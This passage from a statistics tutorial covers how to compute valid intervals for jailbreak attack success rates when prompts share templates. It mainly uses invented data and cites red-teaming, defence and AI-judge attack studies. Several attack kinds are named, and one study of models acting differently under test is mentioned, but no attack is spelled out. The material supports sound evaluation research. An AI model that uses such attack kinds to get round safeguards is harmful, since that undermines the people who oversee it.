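The 13% to 47% interval allows for the choice of templates but not fully for the choice of the requests crossed with them. *Two-way clustering*, which the economists Cameron, Gelbach and Douglas Miller set out in 2011, allows for both:

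variance = variance clustered by template + variance clustered by request − ordinary variance.

The subtraction is necessary because the first two terms both include the variation of each single attempt, which the formula would otherwise count twice.

The table of invented results doesn't show which requests succeeded, so suppose again that requests account for 0.10 of the total variance. Clustering by request alone then gives a standard error of 2.7 points. With the few-family correction, the two-way standard error is

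√(7.3² + 2.7² − 2.05²) = 7.5 points.

A cautious choice is to base the t distribution's degrees of freedom on the grouping with fewer members, here the ten templates.

| Clustered by (invented data) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.05 points | 26% to 34% |
| Requests only | 2.7 points | 25% to 35% |
| Templates only | 7.3 points | 13% to 47% |
| Both | 7.5 points | 13% to 47% |

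Clustering by request alone is an easy mistake, because evaluation software often stores results by question and the base request looks like the question. The resulting interval would be almost as misleading as the binomial one, despite its clustered standard error. Every request goes through the same ten templates, so a strong template raises the success rate of all 50 requests together. This calculation uses only the differences between requests and therefore doesn't measure how much templates vary. The figure of 2.7 points is correct for a claim about these ten templates, but not for one about attacks in general.

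The *pigeonhole bootstrap*, like two-way clustering, accounts for dependence within templates and within requests, but it does so by resampling. The analyst draws ten templates with replacement, separately draws 50 requests with replacement, and keeps every attempt that pairs a drawn template with a drawn request. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates how repeats are counted, using participants and test items. If a participant is drawn twice and an item three times, that participant's response to that item counts six times.

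Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied the method for data such as film ratings, where ratings are related if they share a customer or a film. Netflix's data had more than 100 million ratings, but a typical rating shared its film with about 56,200 others. Resampling individual ratings would therefore understate the variance due to differences between films by a factor of roughly 56,000. In the invented benchmark, the corresponding number is 50, because 50 attempts share each template.

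McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can give exactly the right variance for crossed data. Owen shows that the pigeonhole version overstates it by about twice the ordinary variance when the table is large. If that held for the invented data, the standard error would be 8.1 points instead of the 7.6 that the two-way model implies. But drawing from only ten templates understates the variation between them by about a tenth. The two errors nearly cancel, so the pigeonhole bootstrap gives about 7.6 points. The middle 95% of its estimates would still be narrower than the t interval, because the bootstrap doesn't account for the uncertainty in a standard error estimated from ten templates.

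*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method becomes accurate as the data grow. This is consistent with McCullagh, because the excess Owen found becomes negligible when each template and each request has many attempts. But the proof provides little evidence that the method is accurate for a benchmark with ten templates, however many requests it has.

Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, resampled in much the same way when they tested how easily attackers can manipulate AI judges. For each judge and prompt format, three attacking models ran six automated searches each. Gros and Gleave then tried the best attack from each search on 60 new items, which made 1,080 attempts from 18 attacks. To calculate intervals for differences between prompt formats, they resampled 10,000 times, each time drawing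 searches with replacement within each attacking model and drawing items with replacement.

With GPT-5.4 as the judge of mathematics answers and the simplest prompt format, the attacks succeeded 28% of the time on average, but the success rate had a standard deviation of 36 points between searches. That spread implies a standard error of about 8.5 points, compared with 1.4 from the binomial formula, so the 1,080 attempts gave as much information as roughly 28 independent ones. Gros and Gleave kept the three attacking models fixed in every round, so their intervals describe only what new searches by those models might find. A different attacking model could do better or worse.

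The pigeonhole bootstrap also works when some combinations of template and request are missing, for example because an attack garbled certain requests. Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, extend it to three or more crossed factors, so a tester who also had a sample of human judges, each rating many responses, could resample the judges too.

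## When does a hierarchical model help, and what if the families are not labelled?

A *hierarchical model* gives each family of attempts its own chance of success and treats those chances as draws from a wider distribution. For a balanced benchmark such as the invented one, with 50 attempts per template, it adds little to an interval based on the ten template success rates. It helps more when some templates have only a few attempts, or when each attempt belongs to several groups. Researchers have also adapted the idea to benchmarks that don't record which prompts belong together, but the resulting interval can be much too narrow for a general claim.

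### A success probability for each family

The simplest hierarchical model for attempts that either succeed or fail is the *beta-binomial*. This is the Bayesian model that gave correct coverage when Bowyer and colleagues simulated small benchmarks with clustered questions. Template t has its own success probability, pₜ, which comes from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for values between 0 and 1:

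pₜ ~ Beta( dθ, d(1 − θ) ).

Given pₜ, attempts with that template are independent. The average of pₜ over the whole population of templates is θ, so θ is the population rate. The *concentration*, d, controls how much templates differ. If d is large, every template has a success rate close to θ. If d is well below 1, most templates either nearly always work or nearly always fail. The intraclass correlation depends only on d:

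ρ = 1 / (d + 1).

The ρ of 0.233 in the invented data corresponds to a concentration of about 3.3.

A Bayesian analysis also needs *priors*, distributions describing which values of θ and d are plausible before anyone sees the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that makes every value of θ equally likely and a prior for d with an average of 1. They draw many pairs of θ and d from these priors, calculate how probable the observed successes are under each pair, and resample the pairs in proportion to that probability. The middle 95% of the resampled values of θ is a *credible interval*, which has a 95% chance of containing the population rate if the model and priors are right.

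For the invented data, this gives an interval of about 20% to 50%, centred on 34%, compared with the t interval of 13% to 47%. The lower limit is higher because a beta distribution with an average of 15% would rarely produce three templates as strong as H, I and J. The centre is above the observed 30% partly because the prior for θ is centred on 50%, and ten templates are too few to outweigh it completely.

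### Partial pooling

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a beta distribution for the chance that a jailbreak attempt succeeds. If the prior is Beta(α, β) and k of n attempts succeed, the updated distribution is Beta(α + k, β + n − k). For a template in the beta-binomial model, the mean of the updated distribution is

(dθ + k) / (d + n).

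This is a weighted average of the template's own success rate, k/n, and the population rate, θ. The template's own rate has a weight of n / (n + d), which grows with the number of attempts. Statisticians call this *partial pooling* because it is a compromise between estimating each template separately and giving all templates the same rate.

The table shows the effect on templates A and J, with θ at 30% and d at 3.3. The last two rows show the effect if the tester had tried each template on only five requests.

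| Template (invented data) | Observed rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, 2 successes in 50 | 4% | 5.6% |
| J, 36 successes in 50 | 72% | 69% |
| A, 0 successes in 5 | 0% | 12% |
| J, 4 successes in 5 | 80% | 60% |

With 50 attempts, a template's own results have 94% of the weight and pooling hardly matters, but with five attempts they have only 60%. If all five of template A's attempts fail, its estimate is then 12% instead of zero. This is sensible because five failures are weak evidence that a template never works. Pooling also partly corrects for the luck that helps a template score highest.

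Partial pooling improves the estimates for individual templates, but the interval for θ is still based on a sample of ten templates.

### Templates and requests together

The beta-binomial model has room for only one kind of family. A *logistic mixed model* can include several. For template i and request j,

log-odds of success = β + uᵢ + vⱼ,

where uᵢ is the effect of the template and vⱼ is the effect of the request. Both are random effects, usually drawn from normal distributions with an average of zero, and the model estimates the variance of each. It can also include known features of an attempt, such as the kind of harm, and it still works when some combinations of template and request are missing.

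The equation has no term for how well a particular template suits a particular request, because one response per prompt isn't enough to separate that effect from random variation. *DEPART* (2026), a study of language models across many languages, has only one observation for each combination of model, benchmark and language. It omits the three-way term for the same reason, since the term would "simply re-label noise". A tester who collected several responses to every prompt could include the request-template term.

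Which effects should be random depends on the estimand. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random but the AI model as fixed, because researchers usually choose models on purpose.

Converting β into a percentage gives the success rate of a template in the middle of the distribution, not the population rate. In the invented data, the templates' average log-odds are about −1.12, which corresponds to a success rate of 25%. To get the population rate, the analyst has to draw many template and request effects from their estimated distributions, add them to β, convert each sum into a probability and average the probabilities. With a template variance of 1.5 and no request effects, the average is about 30%. This is higher than 25% because a template above the average log-odds gains more percentage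 points than one equally far below it loses.

### Results from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute

Keller and colleagues at NIST fitted mixed models to the results of 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Their estimates of generalized accuracy, the population rate of correct answers, were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. Part of the narrowing came from running several trials of each question, which also narrowed the intervals in an analysis without a mixed model. The mixed model narrowed them further by making more assumptions about the data, and NIST endorses such models only when they are "well specified".

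A mixed model offers some checks on those assumptions and can reveal problems with the benchmark itself. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the chemistry questions were particularly difficult for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Similar estimates for a jailbreak benchmark might expose a template that fails on every model because of a formatting mistake.

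A mixed model is unlikely to narrow the interval for a templated benchmark in the same way. A model with a random effect for each prompt but none for templates would treat the 500 invented prompts as 500 independent draws. Adding a template effect would correctly widen the interval.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting Bayesian hierarchical models to test results. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. A simple average over all questions is about 78%, because most are reasoning questions. HiBayES puts overall accuracy at roughly two-thirds, midway between the two subjects, with an interval that includes both estimates.

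The simple average is the accuracy on a random question from this collection, while the HiBayES figure weights the two subjects equally. Similarly, if a jailbreak benchmark used one template for more than half of its attempts, a hierarchical model would stop that template from dominating the result, but readers would need to know that the estimand had changed.

The hierarchical model made almost no difference to the uncertainty for individual subjects. For the coding questions, the ordinary 95% binomial interval is 44% to 50%, and the model's is 44% to 49%. Luettgau and colleagues note that their intervals are wider than conventional error bars, but they compare 95% intervals with bars that show one standard error. A hierarchical model accounts only for the groups that the analyst specifies, and theirs has no term for groups of questions within a subject, although one of the reasoning benchmarks,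 RACE-H, has several questions about each passage.

Another of their examples is closer to jailbreak data. They tested AI agents on the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the agents either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model predicted the results better than a binomial model with the same structure. Similarly, many versions of the code attack that Maple, Kumar and Tapwal tested on Mistral-7B never succeeded.

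### A red-teaming study with crossed effects

Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) applied a Bayesian mixed model to red-teaming in *Same Model, Different Weakness*. They translated the 363 pairs of prompts from Van Doren and Ford into Mexican Spanish and tested both languages on four newer models. Nine native speakers of each language rated every response in that language, producing 52,272 ratings. The mixed model for attack success has crossed random effects for prompts and raters.

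The prompt effects had a standard deviation of 1.74 on the log-odds scale, close to the 1.92 in the earlier study. A prompt one standard deviation above average therefore has almost six times the odds of success of an average prompt. With this much variation, an attack that has a 5% chance of success with a typical prompt has an average success rate of about 12% over all prompts. Ford and colleagues conclude that overall success rates depend heavily on which prompts a benchmark contains, and recommend mixed models with prompt effects as the standard for safety evaluation.

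Their comparison of attack strategies shows how few replicates 52,272 ratings can contain. Role-play had 3.14 times the odds of success of prompts that add noise or distractions, with an interval from 1.54 to 6.04. There were 127 role-play prompts and 33 noise prompts. The variation between prompts alone gives the difference in log-odds a standard error of

1.74 × √(1/127 + 1/33) = 0.34,

which implies an interval from about 1.6 to 6.1. This is almost the same as the published one, so the interval is about as wide as it would be with unlimited ratings of the same prompts. A simpler analysis that treated the ratings as independent would have missed nearly all of this uncertainty.

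The model still omits some of the links between ratings. It has no random effect for the response, although nine people rated each one, and none for the 26 red-teamers who wrote the prompts. It also gives each prompt a single effect across all four AI models, apart from differences that its other terms explain, and that may be too simple. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), only 151 of 3,212 jailbreak prompts (4.7%) succeeded at least 90% of the time on each of twelve models. Prompts that are weak on all the models also keep this figure low, so it doesn't measure disagreement between models by itself. But if a prompt's strength varies between AI models, the analyst needs an effect for each combination of prompt and AI model.

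### Priors when there are few families

Ten templates provide limited evidence about how much templates vary, so the prior for that variation affects the interval. Bowyer and colleagues' prior for d implies an average ρ of about 0.6. Luettgau and colleagues' prior for the concentration in the GAIA example has an average of 10, which would imply an average ρ of about 0.2. For the ten invented templates, replacing the first prior with the second lowers the top of the interval from about 50% to about 45%.

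The difference is much greater with only templates D, E and F, the three with similar success rates. The upper limit is then about 65% with Bowyer and colleagues' prior and below 50% with the other. An analyst can't tell from the data which prior is better, so should report the results under both.

In a mixed model, the equivalent choice is a prior for the standard deviation of the template effects, which is about 1.2 in the invented data. Ford and colleagues use a prior that puts a 30% probability on values above 1.2. For differences between subjects, Luettgau and colleagues use one that puts almost no probability on values above 0.4. Using that prior for the invented templates would pull the estimated standard deviation down to roughly 0.4 and make the interval less than half as wide as it should be.

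Luettgau and colleagues recommend a *prior predictive check*, in which the analyst simulates results from the priors before looking at the real ones. This check would catch the mistake here, because nearly all the simulated templates would have success rates within a few percentage points of each other, which is implausible for jailbreaks.

### Finding families from the text

All these models need to know which attempts belong together. Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, proposed a method for prompts without labels, and revised it in 2026 as *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. The revised method works as follows:

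1. Convert each of the n prompts into an embedding.
2. Draw a number of clusters, S, at random from a prior.
3. Divide the prompts into S clusters by repeatedly merging the most similar groups.
4. Give each cluster a single success probability, drawn from Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures), where the counts include all responses to the prompts in that cluster.
5. Average the S probabilities, with equal weight for each cluster.
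6. Weight this average by the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the observed successes under that grouping.
7. Repeat from step 2 thousands of times. The weighted averages give the estimate and its credible interval.

The marginal likelihood favours groupings in which prompts from the same cluster succeed about equally often. But the text alone determines the order in which prompts merge, so the outcomes can influence the number of clusters but not which prompts are grouped together for a given number.

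Llewellyn and colleagues set the prior for S by adding one to a draw from a binomial distribution with 50n trials and a 1% chance of success in each, and capping the result at n. For 58 prompts, this prior has an average of 30 clusters and nearly always gives between 20 and 40, so it is narrower than their description of it as "relatively diffuse" suggests. An analyst who expected 58 prompts to contain only five or six distinct ideas would need a different prior.

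They tested the method on the four Garak subsets and the two small models mentioned earlier, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, which have different architectures. Each subset had 36 to 64 prompts, and the attacks included hiding an instruction in a text for translation and asking the model to repeat a word forever. Using the clusters cut the mean absolute error of predictions for new data by between 4% and 73%. Every cluster appeared in both the fitting and test data, so the results show that the method can predict success on new prompts about familiar subjects, but not how well it predicts success on unfamiliar ones.

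Llewellyn and colleagues also estimate that treating prompts as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. They divide the number of prompts by the number of inferred clusters. This ratio would match the design effect only if all prompts in a cluster had the same chance of success and the clusters were equal in size. The prior for S on its own implies a factor of nearly two, so estimates close to two are weak evidence of clustering.

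### Why did the interval get narrower?

Accounting for related prompts normally widens an interval, but in one of these tests it seems to narrow it. The test contains 58 prompts designed to make a model output terminal control codes. Llewellyn and colleagues analysed Mamba-2.8B's responses in several ways.

| Method | Estimated success rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 31% | 22% to 40% |
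| Bayesian model without clusters | 32% | 31% to 32% |
| Bayesian model with text clusters | 26% | 24% to 28% |

The estimate fell from about 32% to 26% because the clustered model gives equal weight to clusters instead of prompts. The larger clusters must have had higher success rates than the smaller ones. Weighting clusters equally is reasonable if the benchmark contains many near-copies of one easy prompt, but it changes the estimand to the average success rate over distinct subjects.

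The simple interval is wider than the clustered one partly because it covers a broader claim. It treats the 58 prompts as a sample from a larger population, so it includes the variation between prompts. The interval without clusters is about as wide as random variation between responses would make it if these 58 prompts were the only ones of interest. Adding clusters widened that interval from about one point to four, as expected.

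The clustered interval stays narrow because the formula in step 5 averages the success probabilities of the clusters in the benchmark and has no term for clusters that a different benchmark might have contained. For a given grouping, more responses would shrink the interval towards zero width, however few clusters there were. The method therefore estimates a fixed-set rate, where the set consists of subjects instead of prompts.

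Suppose the method identified all ten templates in the invented data correctly. Each template's success rate would have a Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures) distribution, and the average of the ten would have an interval of about 27% to 34%. This is slightly narrower than the binomial interval of 26% to 34%, and about a fifth as wide as the t interval for attacks in general. Knowing the families perfectly would not help, because the model doesn't use differences between families to measure uncertainty.

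For a claim about a population, the model should give the cluster probabilities a shared distribution with an unknown average, as Bowyer and colleagues' model does, and the analyst should report that average. A rough calculation suggests that this could widen the interval for the Mamba result. The simple interval implies that success rates had a standard deviation of at least 35 points between prompts. If there were 30 clusters that varied as much, the standard error would be about 6 points and the interval would be about 13% to 39%.

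Llewellyn and colleagues also ran the analysis with hand-labelled clusters and got an estimate of 20%, which is below the 24% to 28% interval from the text clusters. That interval allows for uncertainty about the number of clusters, but not for the possibility that clustering by text groups the wrong prompts together.

### Similar text and shared weaknesses

Grouping prompts into families by their text assumes that prompts with similar wording exploit similar weaknesses. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, by Ailem and colleagues, casts doubt on this, although none of its benchmarks concerned jailbreaks. If an embedding puts prompts that exploit the same weakness in separate clusters, the estimated effective sample size will be too large.

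Templates also make clustering harder, because an embedding of a finished jailbreak prompt combines the template with the base request. Prompts may cluster by template if the template is long, or by request if it is short. The method puts each prompt in only one cluster, so it can't represent both relationships. In addition, each Garak set is built around one kind of attack, so the clusters within it are variations on that attack. Their results would be correlated if the whole set relied on the same weakness.

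Ailem and colleagues instead grouped together questions that the same models answered correctly. They used the silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1, to measure how distinct the groups were. On the three benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, the scores were between 0.52 and 0.61, compared with 0.21 to 0.29 after they shuffled the results. This approach can find shared weaknesses that are not apparent from the wording, but it needs results from many models. It can also group unrelated questions because they are equally difficult.

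Grouping attempts by their results is risky when the same results are then used to calculate the interval. An algorithm that sorts attempts into successful and unsuccessful groups will produce a high ρ even if the attempts were independent. A tester could avoid this by forming the groups from some models' results and calculating the interval from another's, as long as the models share enough weaknesses for the groups to apply to both.

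## Does clustering change comparisons between models, attacks and defences?

With only ten templates, the invented model's success rate for attacks in general could be from 13% to 47%. But people often use a benchmark to find out which of two models is harder to jailbreak, which kind of attack works better, or whether a defence helps. Clustering matters much less for these comparisons if both sides use the same templates, because a strong template then raises both success rates and its effect largely cancels in the difference. If each kind of attack has its own templates, there is no such cancellation, and adding requests cannot make up for having too few templates.

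### Two models, ten shared templates

Suppose the tester sends the same 500 invented prompts to a second model.

| Template (invented data) | First model, successes out of 50 | Second model, successes out of 50 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| E | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| F | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| G | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| H | 23 | 19 | 4 |
| I | 30 | 26 | 4 |
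| J | 36 | 33 | 3 |
| All ten | 150 (30%) | 125 (25%) | 25 (5 points) |

The usual calculation treats the two ASRs as separate samples of 500 independent attempts. Their standard errors are 2.05 and 1.94 points, so the difference has a standard error of √(2.05² + 1.94²) = 2.8 points. The interval is 5 points plus or minus 5.5, which includes zero, so the tester would report no significant difference.

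That calculation does not use the fact that all ten templates did better against the first model. The ten differences range from 2 to 8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 0.68 points. With the t multiplier of 2.26 for ten templates, the interval is 5 ± 1.5 points.

Miller gives a general formula for this. Let dᵢ be the first model's score on prompt i minus the second model's score, so that it is 1, 0 or −1, and let d̄ be the average difference. Then

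paired clustered standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄) ),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of prompts from the same family, including each prompt paired with itself. For the invented data, this is √10.5 / 500, or 0.65 points, and the correction for having few families raises it to 0.68.

| Analysis (invented data) | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
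| Unpaired, attempts treated as independent | 2.8 points | −0.5 to 10.5 |
| Unpaired, clustered by template | 10.0 points | −16 to 26 |
| Paired, clustered by template | 0.7 points | 3.5 to 6.5 |

The middle row would be correct if the tester had drawn a separate set of ten templates for each model. Readers do roughly the same calculation when they compare two published error bars. The clustered intervals for the two models, 13% to 47% and 10% to 40%, mostly overlap, even though there is strong evidence that the second model does better on attacks like these.

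A bootstrap has to preserve the pairing too. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that control robots, has 500 trials from ten tasks in each test condition. Each round of its bootstrap draws one set of tasks and uses it for all the models. Drawing a new set for each model would bring back the variation that shared tasks remove from the comparison.

### Where the extra precision comes from

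Cancelling the template effects explains only a little of why the interval is narrow. The same question arises in medical trials that recruit patients at several hospitals. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009) show in *Design effect in multicenter studies* that clustering can increase or reduce a trial's power, depending on ρ and on how unevenly the two treatment groups are spread across the hospitals. If both groups are equally represented at every hospital, the design effect for the difference is 1 − ρ. If each hospital has patients from only one group, it is the usual 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

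With ρ at about 0.23, a design effect of 1 − ρ reduces the standard error from 2.8 points to 2.5. The rest of the reduction must come from the requests. The two invented models must get the same result on nearly every prompt, because otherwise chance alone would make the ten differences vary far more than they do.

The interval is probably still a little too narrow. The table implies that the models' results differ on at least 25 prompts. With exactly 25, a paired calculation that ignores templates gives a standard error of 0.97 points. The differences between the models happen to vary less across templates than that calculation predicts, so the estimate of ρ is negative. Analysts usually treat a negative estimate as zero, which gives the safer interval of plus or minus 1.9 points.

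Real models agree less closely. In terms of the correlation r between two models' scores,

variance of the difference = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂.

If the standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but that doesn't follow from the formula.) Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared pairs of models on public leaderboards of knowledge and reasoning questions. Across 40 comparisons, an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

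### When shared templates do not cancel

Cancellation requires a template to help against both models by about the same amount. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 requests each time. According to their Qwen3 judge, these were the results for two of the models:

| Attack | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarer languages | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
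| Nested fiction | 30% | 32% | 2 points |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 0% | 44% | 44 points |
| Persuasion | 22% | 100% | 78 points |
| PAIR | 8% | 34% | 26 points |
| Optimised suffix | 18% | 34% | 16 points |
| Genetic search | 0% | 64% | 64 points |
| Rewriting | 0% | 64% | 64 points |

The average difference is 37 points. Treating each model's 400 results as independent gives an interval of plus or minus 6 points, but the spread of the eight differences gives plus or minus 25. Pairing barely narrows the interval because the correlation between the two models' success rates is about 0.12. The results support the claim that Vicuna is more vulnerable to attacks of this kind, but they don't give a precise estimate of how much more.

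Attacks on a third model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded 23% of the time on average, about half of Vicuna's 47%. But the nested-fiction attack succeeded more often on Qwen3-8B (50%) than on Vicuna (32%), so a benchmark that relied on that attack would have reversed the models' ranking. These eight methods differ much more than templates of a single kind would, which makes them a hard test for cancellation.

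A defence that targets particular templates can create the same problem. Suppose a developer trains the first invented model to refuse anything that uses templates H, I or J, with no effect on the other seven. The ASR falls from 30% to 12.2%. The usual interval for this improvement is 17.8 ± 4.9 points, which looks like strong evidence for the defence. But the differences for the ten templates are seven zeros and reductions of 46, 60 and 72 points, and the interval calculated from them is 17.8 ± 21 points, which includes zero.

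Even the wider interval is hard to interpret, because it is calculated as if the ten templates were random draws, but the developer chose three of them for training. Reporting the two groups separately shows more clearly that the defence stopped every attack that used the three training templates and none that used the other seven. If a tester doesn't know which templates the developer used, a large spread in the differences across templates is a warning sign that the defence may have been trained on some of them.

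Few studies of defences have enough test cases for fine comparisons. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how closely the results of pairs of jailbreak defences matched across a set of harmful behaviours, since a second defence adds little if it fails where the first one does. Resampling the behaviours gave intervals with a median width of 0.343, around estimates mostly near 0.6. The value expected under the null hypothesis was 0.62, so the study could not distinguish any pair of defences from the null.

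Pairing also does not make up for having few items. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, using 20 items and 84 responses to variants of each. For one effect on harmful responses, the ordinary p-value was 0.025, but a cluster bootstrap over the 20 items gave 0.18. The study kept 0.025 as its main result, on the grounds that a few resamples contained almost no contrast in harmful responses and made the bootstrap unstable. The effect had the same sign in 99.5% of resamples, which supports its direction, but with 20 items and a rare outcome, neither p-value is very reliable.

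### Comparing kinds of attack

Now suppose the tester wants to know whether encoding attacks work better than role-play attacks, and tries one template of each type on the same 1,000 requests. The role-play template succeeds 200 times and the encoding template 360 times. A standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁵.

This is overwhelming evidence that one template is stronger than the other. It isn't evidence about encoding and role-play, because two role-play templates could easily differ by as much. Suppose the original ten invented templates are all role-play templates, and the tester picks two, mislabels one as encoding, and runs 1,000 requests through each. If each template keeps its original success rate, the difference is significant for 44 of the 45 possible pairs. The exception is B and C, at 8% and 10%.

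Using the same requests for both templates removes differences between requests from the comparison, but each kind is still represented by a single template. Hurlbert's lake example has the same problem, with only one spot sampled at each depth. The data contain no information about how much templates of the same kind vary, so no formula can produce a valid standard error for the comparison between kinds. Adding more requests would make the p-value smaller without fixing this.

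With several templates of each kind, the tester can measure how much success rates vary between templates of the same kind. Suppose that A, C, E, G and I are role-play templates and the other five use encoding. The average success rates are 26% for role-play and 34% for encoding. The margin of error on this 8-point difference is 8 points if the tester treats attempts as independent, but 35 points if the tester treats templates as the replicates. With 1,000 requests per template instead of 50, the first margin would shrink to about 1.8 points, but the second would still be about 34.

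Maple, Kumar and Tapwal criticise new jailbreak papers for comparing their attacks with a single configuration of an older one. In their results on Mistral-7B, the ranking of two attacks depends on whether the best versions or the averages are compared. The best version of the code attack succeeded on 81% of requests and the best version of PAIR on 69%. Averaged over all the versions they tested, the code attack succeeded only 16% of the time and PAIR 40%. Comparing the best versions is right for an attacker who knows which version is best. The averages depend on which settings the researchers included. A ranking can also depend on how many responses each attack gets, which is a separate problem from clustering.

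### A study with both kinds of comparison

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested whether the instructions given to an AI red-teamer affect how often its attacks succeed. They took five instruction templates from earlier red-teaming exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail. This gave 45 sets of instructions, which were used to make 20,812 judged attempts on five models.

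Instructions that included examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without (p < 0.001). Instructions that defined the harm succeeded less often than those that didn't, at 15.1% compared with 18.7% (p = 0.042). But the presence of examples and definitions varied only between templates, not between versions of the same template. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the templates may therefore explain part of both results.

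The success rates imply that two templates had examples and three did not. There are only ten ways to choose two templates out of five, so a test that shuffled the label "has examples" among the templates could never give a p-value below 0.1, however many attempts there were. The mixed model includes a random effect for the template, which is better than ignoring it, but estimating an average and two template-level effects from five templates leaves only two degrees of freedom. With two degrees of freedom, the test statistics correspond very roughly to p-values of 0.08 for examples and 0.18 for definitions.

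Repeating the experiment with a stronger attacking model produced the same patterns. The results are therefore less likely to be peculiar to one attacker, but the new instructions came from the same five templates, so the repeat adds no evidence about other templates.

The comparison between levels of detail is better designed because every template appeared at all three levels, so differences between templates mostly cancel. The success rate was 18.3% for the broadest description of the harm, 16.1% for the middle level and 17.3% for the most specific. However, the most specific level used only one example of each kind of harm, so there are few replicates other than the templates. The rise from the middle level to the most specific came entirely from psychological harm.

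*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a sycophancy benchmark (sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users), calls this kind of problem a *template confound*, meaning a feature that changes along with the one under study. It points out that no reanalysis can separate the two. The remedy is to write the missing versions, so that each feature varies while the other stays fixed. A red-teaming study could write every instruction template both with and without examples, then analyse the differences within templates.

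### How much does clustering change a difference?

Five studies outside jailbreaking measured the effect of clustering on comparisons, with results that range from almost nothing to a very large correction.

Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten of a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The relevant ρ is for the *difference* between two models, and it is high if questions in the same subject tend to favour the same model. For the third- and fourth-ranked models, it was only 0.0002, but with about 859 questions per subject, that still gives a design effect of 1.19.

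The design effect varied widely between pairs of models, with a median of 1.88 across the nine comparisons. It was 31.5 for the fourth- and fifth-ranked models because much of their 6.6-point gap came from particular subjects. The 95% interval for that gap runs from about 1 to 12 points with clustering, but would extend less than a point either side of the gap without it. Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if the test is too small to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time. Clustering by subject raised the number of unresolved gaps from four to six out of nine.

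Whether this correction is appropriate depends on the claim. MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects are a fixed list, so someone who cares only about those subjects need not treat them as a sample. The number of unresolved gaps also depends on the grouping. Kotawala found five when each subject was split in half, and nine when questions were grouped by how difficult they had proved for the same ten models. The second grouping is weaker evidence because it uses the results to form the clusters.

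In *Who Gets Named*, 2,400 responses clustered by prompt gave only as much information as about 407 independent responses about the overall rate at which models named a person. Applying the same correction to differences between the four models would be wrong, because all four answered every prompt. The study instead shuffled the results among the models within each prompt, 20,000 times. The models' actual rates ranged from 9.3% to 38.0%, and these differences were larger than shuffling could explain. This test shows only whether the models differ on these prompts. Estimating the average difference on new prompts would also require accounting for how much the gaps between models vary from prompt to prompt.

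The same study shows the opposite effect in a comparison between languages. Sixty-six of 180 responses to nine English prompts included a named person, compared with 28 of 180 responses to their translations. Treating all 360 responses as independent gives a p-value of 0.000007. Correcting for clustering raises it to 0.074, and a test on the nine pairs of prompts gives 0.095. Each response belonged to only one language, so collecting twenty responses per prompt could not make up for having so few pairs of prompts.

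Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied AI agents that save their own answers and later retrieve them, which can let false records take over the agent's memory. Each random seed selected a topic, and five models ran on that topic. For overall takeover rates, the design effect was 3.75 in an analysis of nine seeds and about 3.6 in an analysis of 44. Comparisons between two treatments on the same seeds still needed a small correction, with a design effect between 1.14 and 1.47.

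Three seeds would not have revealed this. In samples of three from the same data, the design effect for overall rates appeared to be between 1.33 and 1.68. One model's takeover rate was zero with three seeds and 68% with 44. When the researchers replaced the three-seed control group with the larger one, none of their pass-or-fail verdicts on the treatments changed. They also note that a sign test on three seeds cannot give a p-value below 0.25, even if all three favour the same treatment.

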